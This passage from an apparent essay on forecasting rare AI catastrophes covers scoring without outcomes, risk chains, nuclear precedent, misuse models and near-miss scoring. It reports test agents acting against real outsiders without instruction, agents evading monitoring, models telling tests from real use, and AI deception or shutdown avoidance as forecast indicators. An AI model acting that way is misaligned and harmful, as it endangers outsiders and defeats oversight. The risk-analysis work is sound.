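if the judge rules "no": [(1 − *m*)*S*₀ − *aS*₁] / (1 − *a* − *m*)

Suppose the judge misses 20% of failures and raises false alarms in 10% of cases without one. A forecaster gives one company a 30% chance of a failure. Her true Brier score would be 0.49 if the failure happened and 0.09 if it didn't.

| | Judge rules "yes" | Judge rules "no" | Average if it happened | Average if it didn't |
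|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Corrected | 0.604 | 0.033 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

When the failure happened, the judge rules "yes" 80% of the time, so the forecaster's corrected score averages 0.8 × 0.604 + 0.2 × 0.033 = 0.49, the same score she would get if the true outcome were known. The corrected score is also right on average when the failure didn't happen, and for any forecast she makes. If the original scoring rule is proper, the corrected rule is proper too.

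Under the uncorrected Brier score, a forecaster who believes a failure has a 2% chance would do best to state 11.4%, the probability that the judge will rule "yes" (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1).

The correction makes individual scores noisier. In the table, the gap between the scores for a "yes" and a "no" grows from 0.40 to 0.57. If both error rates were 40%, it would grow to 2.0, and the assessor would need far more questions to tell good forecasters from bad ones. If the rates add up to 100%, the rulings contain no information and the formula no longer works.

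The assessor also needs to know the judge's error rates accurately. If the judge raises false alarms 10% of the time but the assessor thinks it is 8%, a forecaster who believes the probability of an event is 2% would get her best expected score by reporting 4.7%.

Nobody has a judge with known error rates for AI catastrophes. Liu and Chen's method instead uses other forecasters' answers as the substitute outcome and estimates the error rates from how often people agree. It counts how often one person says "yes", how often two people both say "yes" to the same question, and how often three do. These counts give three equations for the two error rates and the share of events that happen. The assessor must also know whether that share is above or below half, because otherwise the same counts could come from a crowd that is usually right or one that is usually wrong. The method needs many similar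 questions and assumes that people's errors are independent given the true answer.

### Proxy scores and self-resolving markets

Proxy scoring skips the correction and scores a forecast *p* directly against a substitute probability *m*, such as the crowd's mean. If the true probability is *q* and *m* equals *q* on average, the expected penalty is

(*p* − *q*)² + variance of *m*

The forecaster can't control the variance, so she does best by stating *q*. This depends on the substitute being unbiased. Lehmann reports that Atanasov and colleagues tested proxy scoring on low-probability events and found that it improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. This is encouraging for forecasts of rare harms, though the crowd presumably had some information about the events tested.

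Scores of this kind can also identify more accurate forecasters. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) applied five peer-based scores to 14 sets of human forecasts. Without using any outcomes, they averaged only the forecasts of the people with the best peer scores, taking the top tenth or the top ten people, whichever was more. The Brier score was about 0.11 across the 14 sets, compared with 0.145 for the plain average of everyone's forecasts. Lower scores are better, and both figures are converted from the paper's 0-to-2 scale to the usual 0-to-1 scale.

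In a self-resolving prediction market, traders take turns revising a probability. After each trade the market closes with a fixed chance, say 5%, so nobody knows who will trade last. The organiser pays earlier traders for moving the price towards the final one and gives the last few a flat fee. If the price ends at 10%, someone who moved it from 4% to 8% makes a profit, while someone who moved it from 8% to 20% makes a loss. This method assumes that the last trader is honest and, having seen every earlier trade, knows more than the others. If traders expect later ones to copy them, a mistaken price can last until the market closes.

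### The XPT's result

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, so participants gave their own forecasts and predicted other people's. The Forecasting Research Institute calls skill at this "intersubjective accuracy". Its report on the tournament found that participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of existential risk.

People with lower forecasts could be better at guessing other people's forecasts even if nobody knew more than anyone else about AI or about other people. Their better guesses therefore don't show that the lower forecasts are more likely to be right. Suppose the median forecast is 1%, and everyone guesses that it lies halfway between 1% and their own forecast. Someone who forecasts 0.1% will guess 0.55% and miss by 0.45 percentage points. Someone who forecasts 20% will guess 10.5% and miss by 9.5 points. Low forecasts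 can't be far below the median in percentage points, so people who make them have less room for error. The XPT participants most concerned about AI risk did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts, as expected under this explanation.

An assessor could reduce this problem by measuring errors as ratios and comparing people whose own forecasts are equally far from the median. If the median were 1%, for example, people who say 0.2% could be compared with people who say 5%. If the 0.2% group still predicted others better, their lower estimates would be due less to this effect.

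The organiser's choice of panel also determines which side will look more accurate. The best-scoring forecast for extinction from AI is 0.38% with a panel of superforecasters and 3% with a panel of AI experts, because those are the two groups' medians.

A better argument for taking the result seriously is that people who can predict their opponents' forecasts may understand their arguments, and those who understand more arguments may forecast better. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that people with good peer scores were also more accurate on real outcomes. But in the XPT, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk. If intersubjective accuracy reflected skill at predicting real outcomes, we would expect the two results to be more alike.

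### Anchors and thin evidence

In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring worked about as well as traditional scoring in the settings where researchers tested it. They doubt that it works for forecasts of extinction, because they think the case for it assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that forecasters have no easier way to predict one another.

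Publishing the XPT's medians may have undermined the second assumption. Anyone in a later tournament can look up 0.38% and 3%, and will expect others to do the same. Looking them up is the quick search from the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie. If 51 members of a team of 100 copy 0.38%, the team's median will be 0.38% whatever the other 49 discover, and the new tournament will seem to confirm the old one.

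Karger and colleagues anticipated lazy forecasters, though not this particular anchor. They recommend recruiting people who care about their reputations, requiring everyone to contribute to team discussions, and having outside judges reward good written reasons. Someone who only copied a number would miss the reward for written reasons. In the 2021 experiment, people under reciprocal scoring spent a median of 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 41 under the Brier score and 37 with the lottery, so they don't seem to have looked for a shortcut. But they had no published panel median to copy.

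These safeguards can make people work, but they can't ensure that the work is informative. Karger and colleagues' model assumes that a forecaster who puts in effort *e* has a typical error of 1/√*e*, so four times the effort halves the error. That may be roughly true for next month's oil price, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is so little evidence about extinction from AI that effort hardly changes anyone's starting view. The XPT supports their argument, since the experts' and superforecasters' estimates did not converge after four months of work. At least one group must therefore have worked hard without getting close to the truth. Bob and Charlie also lose their reason to work if serious modelling can lead to either 3% or 0.38%.

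A defender of reciprocal scoring could answer that the realistic alternative is no reward for accuracy, and the unrewarded group did worse in the experiment. This seems a good reason to use the method for questions where research turns up facts, such as how many companies a proposed safety rule would cover or how much it would delay their products. It is a weaker reason to trust the method's results on extinction.

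### A bias that everyone shares

Comparing the Covid-19 forecasters with one another could not reveal their main weakness, which was that they predicted too few deaths. Their pooled median forecast for American deaths in 2020 was about 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, with a 95th percentile of 300,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. If both teams had a median of 280,000 for 2020, someone who correctly forecast 379,000 would have been 99,000 away from the other team's median and earned a smaller prize than someone who said 280,000.

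We can see why by writing each forecast as the truth *θ*, plus a bias *b* that everyone shares, plus an individual error *ε*. The difference between two people's forecasts is

(*θ* + *b* + *ε*₁) − (*θ* + *b* + *ε*₂) = *ε*₁ − *ε*₂

Subtracting one forecast from another cancels the shared bias *b*, so comparing forecasters can reveal their individual errors but not *b*. Adding more forecasters doesn't help, because larger teams average away more of the individual errors, and two teams that share the bias then agree more closely.

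Suppose that each of 1,000 possible AI accidents has a 1% chance of happening, but almost every forecaster has read the same alarming reports and says 5%. Erik also says 5%, while Dora says 1%. The table shows their expected scores per question under the methods above. The units differ between rows, but lower is always better.

| Forecasts scored against | Dora (1%) | Erik (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes, Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0115 |
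| Other team's median or crowd's mean (reciprocal or proxy scoring) | 0.0016 | 0 |
| Peers' rulings, with error rates inferred from agreement (surrogate scoring) | 0.0491 | 0.0475 |
| Final market price of 5%, log score with its sign reversed | 0.240 | 0.199 |

Dora is the better forecaster, but Erik ranks first on every substitute score. If everyone had shared a bias towards complacency instead, the most complacent forecaster would have ranked first by the same arithmetic.

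The row for surrogate scoring assumes that the peers all rely on the same reports, answer "yes" on the same 5% of the questions, and so never disagree. Liu and Chen's equations then imply that nobody makes mistakes. If everyone copies a website that predicts 30 accidents from a list of 100 possible ones, and only 10 happen, the real false-alarm rate is at least 20 in 90, or 22%, but the equations give zero. The method can detect people who say "yes" to everything, because their answers contain no information, but it can't detect people who vary their answers and take them all from the same bad source.

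Something similar may have happened in one of the 14 data sets that Wang and colleagues used, in which 20 people answered 90 questions. Averaging the forecasts of the people with the best peer scores gave a Brier score between 0.26 and 0.27, worse than averaging everyone's forecasts (0.24) or answering 50% throughout (0.25). The majority was right on only 62% of these questions, so agreeing with other people was not a reliable sign of knowledge. Peer scores can still help when the majority is often wrong, as they did on another data set where it was right even less often.

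Wang and colleagues advise caution in scoring forecasters against one another when they have discussed the questions beforehand, or when they are machines with similar training data and methods. XPT participants argued in teams for months, and many of the experts came from a community that had debated AI risk for years. A panel of language models trained on much the same text could agree even more closely without being more accurate.

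## Breaking a rare catastrophe into steps that can be observed

People who share a bias can't find it by comparing their forecasts, but they may find it by comparing parts of those forecasts with data. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, yet some of the events that could lead to one are common enough to count. A forecaster can write the catastrophe as a chain of steps, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and multiply:

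P(catastrophe) = P(*s*₁) × P(*s*₂|*s*₁) × P(*s*₃|*s*₁, *s*₂) × …

Each factor is the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. Here is an invented chain for one AI company over one year, with a 90% range for each step.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Best estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent attacks outside computer systems | 30% | 10% | 90% |
| The attack gets past the company's monitoring | 15% | 5% | 45% |
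| It reaches a system that controls vital infrastructure | 1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| More than 100 people die as a result | 4% | 0.4% | 40% |
| **Product** | **0.0018%** | **0.000002%** | **1.6%** |

The product of the high values is 810,000 times the product of the low values. That overstates the uncertainty if the errors are independent, because the forecaster is unlikely to be too low on every step at once. If *k*ᵢ is the factor by which step *i* could be off in either direction, the factor *K* for the product is then roughly

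ln *K* = √[(ln *k*₁)² + (ln *k*₂)² + …]

With factors of 3, 3, 10 and 10, *K* is about 37, so the 90% range runs from about 1 in 2 million to 1 in 1,500. If the forecaster is too optimistic about AI in general, the errors will be in the same direction and the true range will be wider.

Calculating expected deaths requires the average probability, which is nearly 0.02%, about ten times the best estimate of 0.0018%. With ranges this wide, the average is much higher because high values raise it more than low values reduce it.

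The range also shows where data would help most. Measuring the third step perfectly would reduce *K* from 37 to 16, whereas doing the same for the first step, which is much easier to observe, would reduce it only to 31.

### Dependent steps and missing routes

The most common mistake with such chains is to treat dependent steps as independent. Suppose a company has two monitoring systems, and each misses 10% of attacks. Multiplying gives a 1% chance that both miss the same attack. But suppose one attack in ten comes from an agent that understands how the monitoring works, and each system misses 80% of those attacks and about 2% of the rest. Each system still misses about 10% of attacks overall, but both miss 6.4%. If the company added a third system of the same kind, all three would miss about 5% of attacks, while multiplying would give 0.1%.

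The company could avoid this error by testing the second system only on attacks that the first one missed. It would find a miss rate of 64%, which is the conditional probability needed for the chain. Dependence can also reduce the risk, for example if an early attack alerts the staff.

The other mistake is to leave out routes to the same outcome. AI could also cause more than 100 deaths through a medical error or by helping a terrorist, and the chain above contains neither. Even if every estimate in the chain is right, their product is a lower bound on the total probability. If ten equally likely routes exist and the forecaster has thought of one, the forecast is about ten times too low, and more data on the known route won't reveal the error.

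### The nuclear record

Nuclear engineers faced both problems when they tried to estimate the risk of an accident that had never happened. At first they estimated it directly. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts about an accident in which the emergency cooling and the containment both failed. The Commission put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

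The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a more detailed estimate in its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the three-year study, which involved 60 people. His team drew event trees, which start from a first failure, such as a burst pipe, and branch according to whether each safety system works. For each system they also drew a fault tree, which traces that system's failure back to pumps, valves and human mistakes. Engineers had data on these causes but none on a melted core.

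The team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. It put the chance of an accident with ten or more early deaths at 1 in 3 million per reactor per year, so about one core melt in 150 would lead to such an accident. The team conceded that it could not prove it had considered every route to an accident, but thought it unlikely that any it had missed would significantly change the risk.

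A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". In the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock writes that the committee also criticised the "soothing tones" of the executive summary, and that the NRC disavowed the summary. Two months later, in March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

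American reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years. At the study's estimate of one melted core per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing one so soon was about 2%. At the top of its range, one per 4,000, the chance was about 10%. These low probabilities overstate the evidence against the study, because anyone who judges the forecast immediately after an accident has chosen the moment because of the outcome. About 100 American reactors then ran for more than four decades without another melted core. The full record is therefore one melted core in roughly 4,500 reactor-years, and the study's estimate gives a 20% chance of at least one in that time. The 95% interval for the observed rate runs from about 1 in 180,000 reactor-years to 1 in 800, so even the full record can't show whether the estimate was right. Part of that record also comes from reactors that were safer than those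 Rasmussen's team analysed.

Worldwide, cores also melted in one reactor at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. With Three Mile Island, that makes five reactors in about 20,000 reactor-years, while the study's rate implies one meltdown over that period. If meltdowns were independent, that rate would give a 0.4% chance of five or more. But one tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, and counting three accidents instead of five reactors raises the chance to 8%. The comparison is also imperfect because the study did not cover Chernobyl's reactor design.

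The dispute over the study's uncertainty range continued after Three Mile Island. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper titled with the study's report number, compares the study's estimate with the records of American commercial reactors, of reactors worldwide, and of reactors worldwide plus those of the US Navy. The Lewis committee had claimed that the range was "greatly understated", but the paper cites an industry report that found it might be too narrow, though not necessarily by that much.

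The study did better at identifying weak points. Wellock notes that it had named small coolant leaks and operator error as important contributors to the risk, and both played a part at Three Mile Island. The study would have been more useful for deciding what to repair than for deciding whether reactors were safe enough.

### Scoring near misses

In the summer of 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to learn from events that could have led to a damaged core but didn't. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) dates the programme's first major report to 1982, covering events from 1969 to 1979. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that analysts rank each event by its conditional core damage probability. They take the failures that happened as given and calculate the chance that everything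 else needed for core damage would also have failed. If a fire disables one of two cooling systems, and the other fails once in 500 uses, the event scores 1/500.

The programme examines many more events than it scores. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 event reports from American plants in 2024, of which analysts screened out 141 and studied the other 24. An earlier NRC annual report counted 138 near misses over a decade. It dated the last "significant" near miss, meaning one with a score of at least 0.001, to 2002.

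Near misses can limit a risk estimate much sooner than accidents can. One hundred reactors that run for ten years without core damage rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 330 per reactor-year. Suppose those reactors had 138 near misses, each scored as having less than a 0.001 chance of leading to core damage. The scores add up to less than 0.138 expected cases in 1,000 reactor-years, or less than 1 in 7,000 per reactor-year. This limit is about 20 times tighter, but it holds only if the scores are right. Analysts calculate them with models of the same kind as the original study, so a route to core damage that is missing from the models can make an event look harmless.

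An average rate can also hide large differences. A later NRC study found that losing all power contributed to the risk at every plant it examined, but other important accident sequences varied substantially from plant to plant. AI companies differ in their models, monitoring and customers, so a chain of steps built for one company may not suit another.

### Risk models for AI misuse

Researchers have begun to build similar models for AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Most of the lead researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, and a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), gives the method in full. For each kind of attack, they calculate

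yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of up to 14 steps, such as getting into a network and moving between its machines. Murray and colleagues ask for the probability of each step given success in the previous one. They also condition every estimate on the AI system's benchmark performance, which removes some of the dependence between steps that arises because a more capable system is better at all of them.

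| Part of the model | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| All four factors without AI | Crime data, security companies' reports and past cases, with one expert reviewing each model |
| What AI systems can do | Scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench |
| How AI changes the factors for ransomware against small companies | Judgements of nine experts |
| How AI changes the factors for the other eight kinds of attack | Judgements of a language model playing five experts |

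The measurements therefore cover attacks carried out without AI and the performance of AI outside real attacks, and connecting the two takes judgement. Even the baseline data are weak, because attackers seldom publish their failures and victims often hide their losses. For the ransomware model, each expert had to give about 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with a discussion in between. Nine of the 43 people invited took part.

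Murray and colleagues used the ransomware model to compare the experts' estimates with the language model's. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the experts'. If they were 70% lower for all three quantities in the formula, its estimate of total harm would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the experts' figure. This helps explain why the experts' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times higher.

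A separate expert also checked all the language model's estimates for implausible values. In Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray*, Murray says a superforecaster joined one session with AI experts to challenge their reasoning. These checks can catch careless estimates, but none compares the models' results with later attacks. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and say nobody should read them as forecasts or use the exact numbers for decisions yet.

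In two of the nine models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, current AI oddly reduced the expected harm. The language model's stated reason was that AI tools could mislead attackers, but its ranges were also narrower than those in the baseline data. Murray and colleagues calculate the average of a quantity as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. If the baseline damage is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $30 million, the average is $6.5 million. If the range narrows to between $1 million and $3 million, the average drops to $2 million, and the expected harm falls by more than two-thirds even though the most likely value hasn't changed.

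The models also don't account for safeguards limiting attackers' use of the AI system or for defenders adapting. Both omissions tend to overstate the harm, while leaving out entirely new kinds of attack understates it. The nine models cover only selected kinds of attack, so adding up their estimates would not give the total risk from AI-assisted hacking.

### Extrapolating from common behaviour to rare behaviour

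A developer can measure some early steps directly by testing its model, but users will send far more queries than any test contains. Even if a model refuses a dangerous request every time someone tries it, the probability of a harmful answer is not zero. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test what would happen in a large deployment. They calculated the probability *p* of a harmful answer to each query, mostly from the probabilities the model gives to possible words, and studied how the highest values of *p* grow as the number of queries increases.

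Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from shorter records, suggests how to extend the pattern. Jones and colleagues give each query a score of −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Among the highest scores, they expect the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score to fall in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. If *Q*(*n*) is the value of *p* that one query in *n* exceeds, the line implies

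−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* come from the fit. So each time *n* grows tenfold, −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same proportion. Here is an invented example in which it shrinks by a third.

| Queries at least this risky | Chance of a harmful answer | −ln of that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 | 6.1 |
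| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 | 4.1 |

A tester who sent 1,000 queries would probably see no harmful answers, but could forecast that the riskiest of 100,000 queries would produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest *p* among 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

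On average, the forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. One reason for the large errors may be that the method relies on only ten queries, so an unusual test set can tilt the line. Errors were much smaller when Jones and colleagues forecast how likely a model was to choose a misaligned answer, such as one that would increase its own power, but those forecasts were about artificial multiple-choice questions.

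No test extrapolated beyond about three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would require six. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, though they haven't tested this. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory for unseen queries. If a share *q* of queries exceeds some danger level, the chance that at least one of *n* queries exceeds it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 1 in 100,000, the chance over 100,000 queries is 63%. The formula treats the queries as independent draws, but someone who finds a query that works may repeat and share it.

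Even a perfect forecast of this kind would cover only the first step, in which a model gives a harmful answer. Someone would still have to act on the answer and succeed. Murray and colleagues suspect that extreme values of damage per attack also contribute much of the expected harm, and recommend modelling them separately. That would be difficult for AI, because extreme value theory requires a record of smaller losses with causes similar to those of the largest.

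### The incidents of 2026 as data

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its hacking exercises had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs, although nobody had told the agents to do it. That is 8% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 14%. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

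The 8% is the combined rate for the seven models AISI tested, and their individual rates varied widely. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, a rate of 9 in 43, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 1 in 35, or 3%, and the other five models had none in 44. Testing the same seven models in different proportions would have given a different overall rate.

The interval is also too narrow, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. If every pair of runs had a correlation of 0.02, the 122 runs would give about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 3% and 22%.

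More importantly, the 8% rate describes agents under test conditions, not deployed systems. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it had not told them to avoid acting against outsiders. Their task was to break into a simulated network, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it appear that no permitted solution existed. At the same rate, about 82,000 of a million ordinary agent sessions would involve such actions, but AISI reports no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

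We can't divide the 8% by a standard factor to account for safeguards, because nobody has measured one. AISI could estimate it by repeating the exercise and changing one condition at a time: turning the filters on, making the task solvable, and explicitly banning outside contact. AISI would need about 3,000 runs without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

Such tests could still underestimate the risk if models behave better when they know they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now tell tests from real use more often. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that their actions were real.

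Even so, the incident is evidence about the early steps in a chain leading to catastrophe. It shows that some agents will take unauthorised action against outsiders without specific prompting, which a forecaster might have thought very unlikely under any conditions. It also gives a little information about the next step, since a human reviewer stopped the most serious attempt. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

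An AI version of the NRC's programme would score each of the ten runs by how close it came to serious harm. Suppose reviewers would miss one such attempt in 20, and one missed attempt in 100 would cause serious damage. A run would then score 1 in 2,000. Researchers could measure the first rate by testing reviewers who had agreed to take part, but they would have to estimate the second mostly by judgement.

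The NRC can also turn its scores into a yearly rate because plants must report certain events and it knows how long every reactor has run. For AI agents, nobody outside the companies knows how many comparable runs there are, and an incident enters the record only if someone notices and discloses it. AISI found this incident through general security monitoring and is now checking past tests for behaviour it may have missed. If the number of reported incidents doubles next year, agents may have become more dangerous, or companies may have run twice as many agents or become better at noticing incidents.

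## Choosing near-term questions that would change long-range estimates

A question that can be answered soon can test a forecaster's short-range accuracy without giving her a reason to change her long-range estimate. For example, we could ask forecasters how many AI incidents companies will report next year. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 3% might still say 3% whether the answer is 20 or 200, because she thinks the count mostly reflects how willing companies are to report.

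The answers to many popular questions would barely change long-range estimates. When the Forecasting Research Institute looked for widely followed AI questions on Manifold, the one with the most traders (1,023) was about AI-made films. Superforecasters estimated that its answer would change their view of extinction risk by 0.00% of the maximum.

### Value of information

Value of information measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change her estimate on another. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, calculate it from her own probabilities. Let *U* be the catastrophe and *c* an indicator, an event that might happen sooner. The forecaster states P(*U*), P(*c*) and P(*U*|*c*), and the rules of probability then give her estimate if the indicator doesn't happen:

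P(*U*|not *c*) = [P(*U*) − P(*c*) P(*U*|*c*)] / [1 − P(*c*)]

The next step is to measure how far each answer would move her. The distance from an old estimate *p* to a new estimate *q* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

If *q* is right, this is how much her expected log score improves when she states *q* instead of *p*. The value of information is the average distance over the two possible answers:

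VOI = P(*c*) × *D*(P(*U*|*c*), P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × *D*(P(*U*|not *c*), P(*U*))

Someone who is already almost certain has little left to learn, so her VOI will be low for every question. To compare people with different starting estimates, McCaslin and colleagues divide by the most she could learn, which is the value of being told whether the catastrophe will happen:

Percentage of maximum = VOI / {−P(*U*) ln P(*U*) − [1 − P(*U*)] ln[1 − P(*U*)]}

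The Forecasting Research Institute gives probabilities we can use in these formulas. A sceptic initially puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the chance of an indicator occurring at 20%.

| | Indicator happens | Indicator doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| New estimate of catastrophe | 3.37% | 0.41% |
| Distance from 1% | 0.0175 | 0.0023 |
| Probability × distance | 0.0035 | 0.0018 |

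The value of information (VOI) is 0.0035 + 0.0018 = 0.0053. The maximum for a forecaster who starts at 1% is 0.0560, so the indicator scores about 9.5% of that maximum. The answer would either more than triple her estimate or cut it by more than half, but she expects it to remove less than a tenth of her uncertainty.

A dramatic indicator can score much lower. If an event would raise the same sceptic's estimate from 1% to 50%, but she gives it only a 1 in 10,000 chance, it scores 0.3%. The score is low because she is nearly sure the event won't happen, and its absence would barely change her estimate.

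### The conditional trees study

To find questions with a high value of information, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, then suggested events at successive dates that would change that estimate a lot. Each event had to be at least 10% likely. The resulting diagram, called a "conditional tree", splits at each event into "yes" and "no" branches, each leading to a new estimate. Question writers turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions.

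Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the chance of extinction from AI at 1% or less, spent about a minute on each question. McCaslin and colleagues used these quick answers, along with guesses about what experts would say, to choose a shorter list, and the superforecasters then had about 20 minutes for each question. They rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular ones from Manifold and Metaculus, though one superforecaster missed this later round. Eleven experts who were more worried about AI each rated a few of the questions.

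Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the platform questions (*p* = .025). For questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The table shows how informative some of the questions were, as an average percentage of the maximum.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
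|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response barely reduces the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to disable an AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
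| Experts think an extinction-level pathogen is feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Investigators or a leading lab find that its AI acted deceptively | 2030 | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Human–machine intelligence parity (from Metaculus) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

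Most of the scores are small, so a question can score nine times higher than another and still score low. Only five of the 23 questions scored above 1% with the superforecasters, and even the best would remove only about 6% of their uncertainty.

One person's answers also account for much of the result. On the question about AI shutting people out of their money or the vote, one superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise the extinction estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of this person's extinction estimate therefore comes from cases where the event happens (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), and the question scores 25% of the maximum. The other seven average about 0.5%. Without this answer, the interview questions resolving by 2030 would average about 0.8% instead of 1.2%, still more than six times the platform questions' average.

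The ninefold ratio also favours the interview questions because McCaslin and colleagues selected most of them for their expected value of information, partly using ratings from the same superforecasters, but selected the platform questions for popularity. They picked one interview question at random from the low scorers. This question, about AI systems buying goods by themselves, scored only 0.02%, lower than most of the platform questions. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that people who aim for informative questions should be expected to beat platforms that don't.

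The screening was also unreliable. It initially excluded the question about a million deaths, which the superforecasters later gave the highest score. A version of the method that uses fewer resources should probably keep more questions and allow more than a minute to assess each one.

The ratings can't reliably rank the questions, because none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. There is somewhat better evidence that the experts expect to learn more from distant events. Questions resolving by 2030 scored 0.63% on average, while those resolving between 2040 and 2070 scored 5.9% (*p* = .043). This is the trade-off between rigor and relevance again, because the questions the experts expect to learn most from will take decades to resolve.

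The same event can also move people's estimates in opposite directions. If there were no aligned AGI by 2070, the experts would raise their estimates by a factor of 1.5 on average, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters assumed a world without aligned AGI would probably have no AGI at all. Using this question to settle the dispute might leave the two groups further apart.

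### What the two camps could not settle by 2030

The superforecasters who rated these questions had already spent weeks arguing with people who were much more worried. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants and asked them to find the near-term questions that best explained their disagreement. The project ran for eight weeks in 2023, during which the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

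The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to events outside the project, namely the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

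One of the strongest near-term questions was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would change their estimates. The concerned participants said they would worry less if years of progress passed without one. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, about 5%.

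There is a mathematical reason why such reductions tend to be small. Suppose a concerned forecaster and a sceptic give these probabilities:

| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
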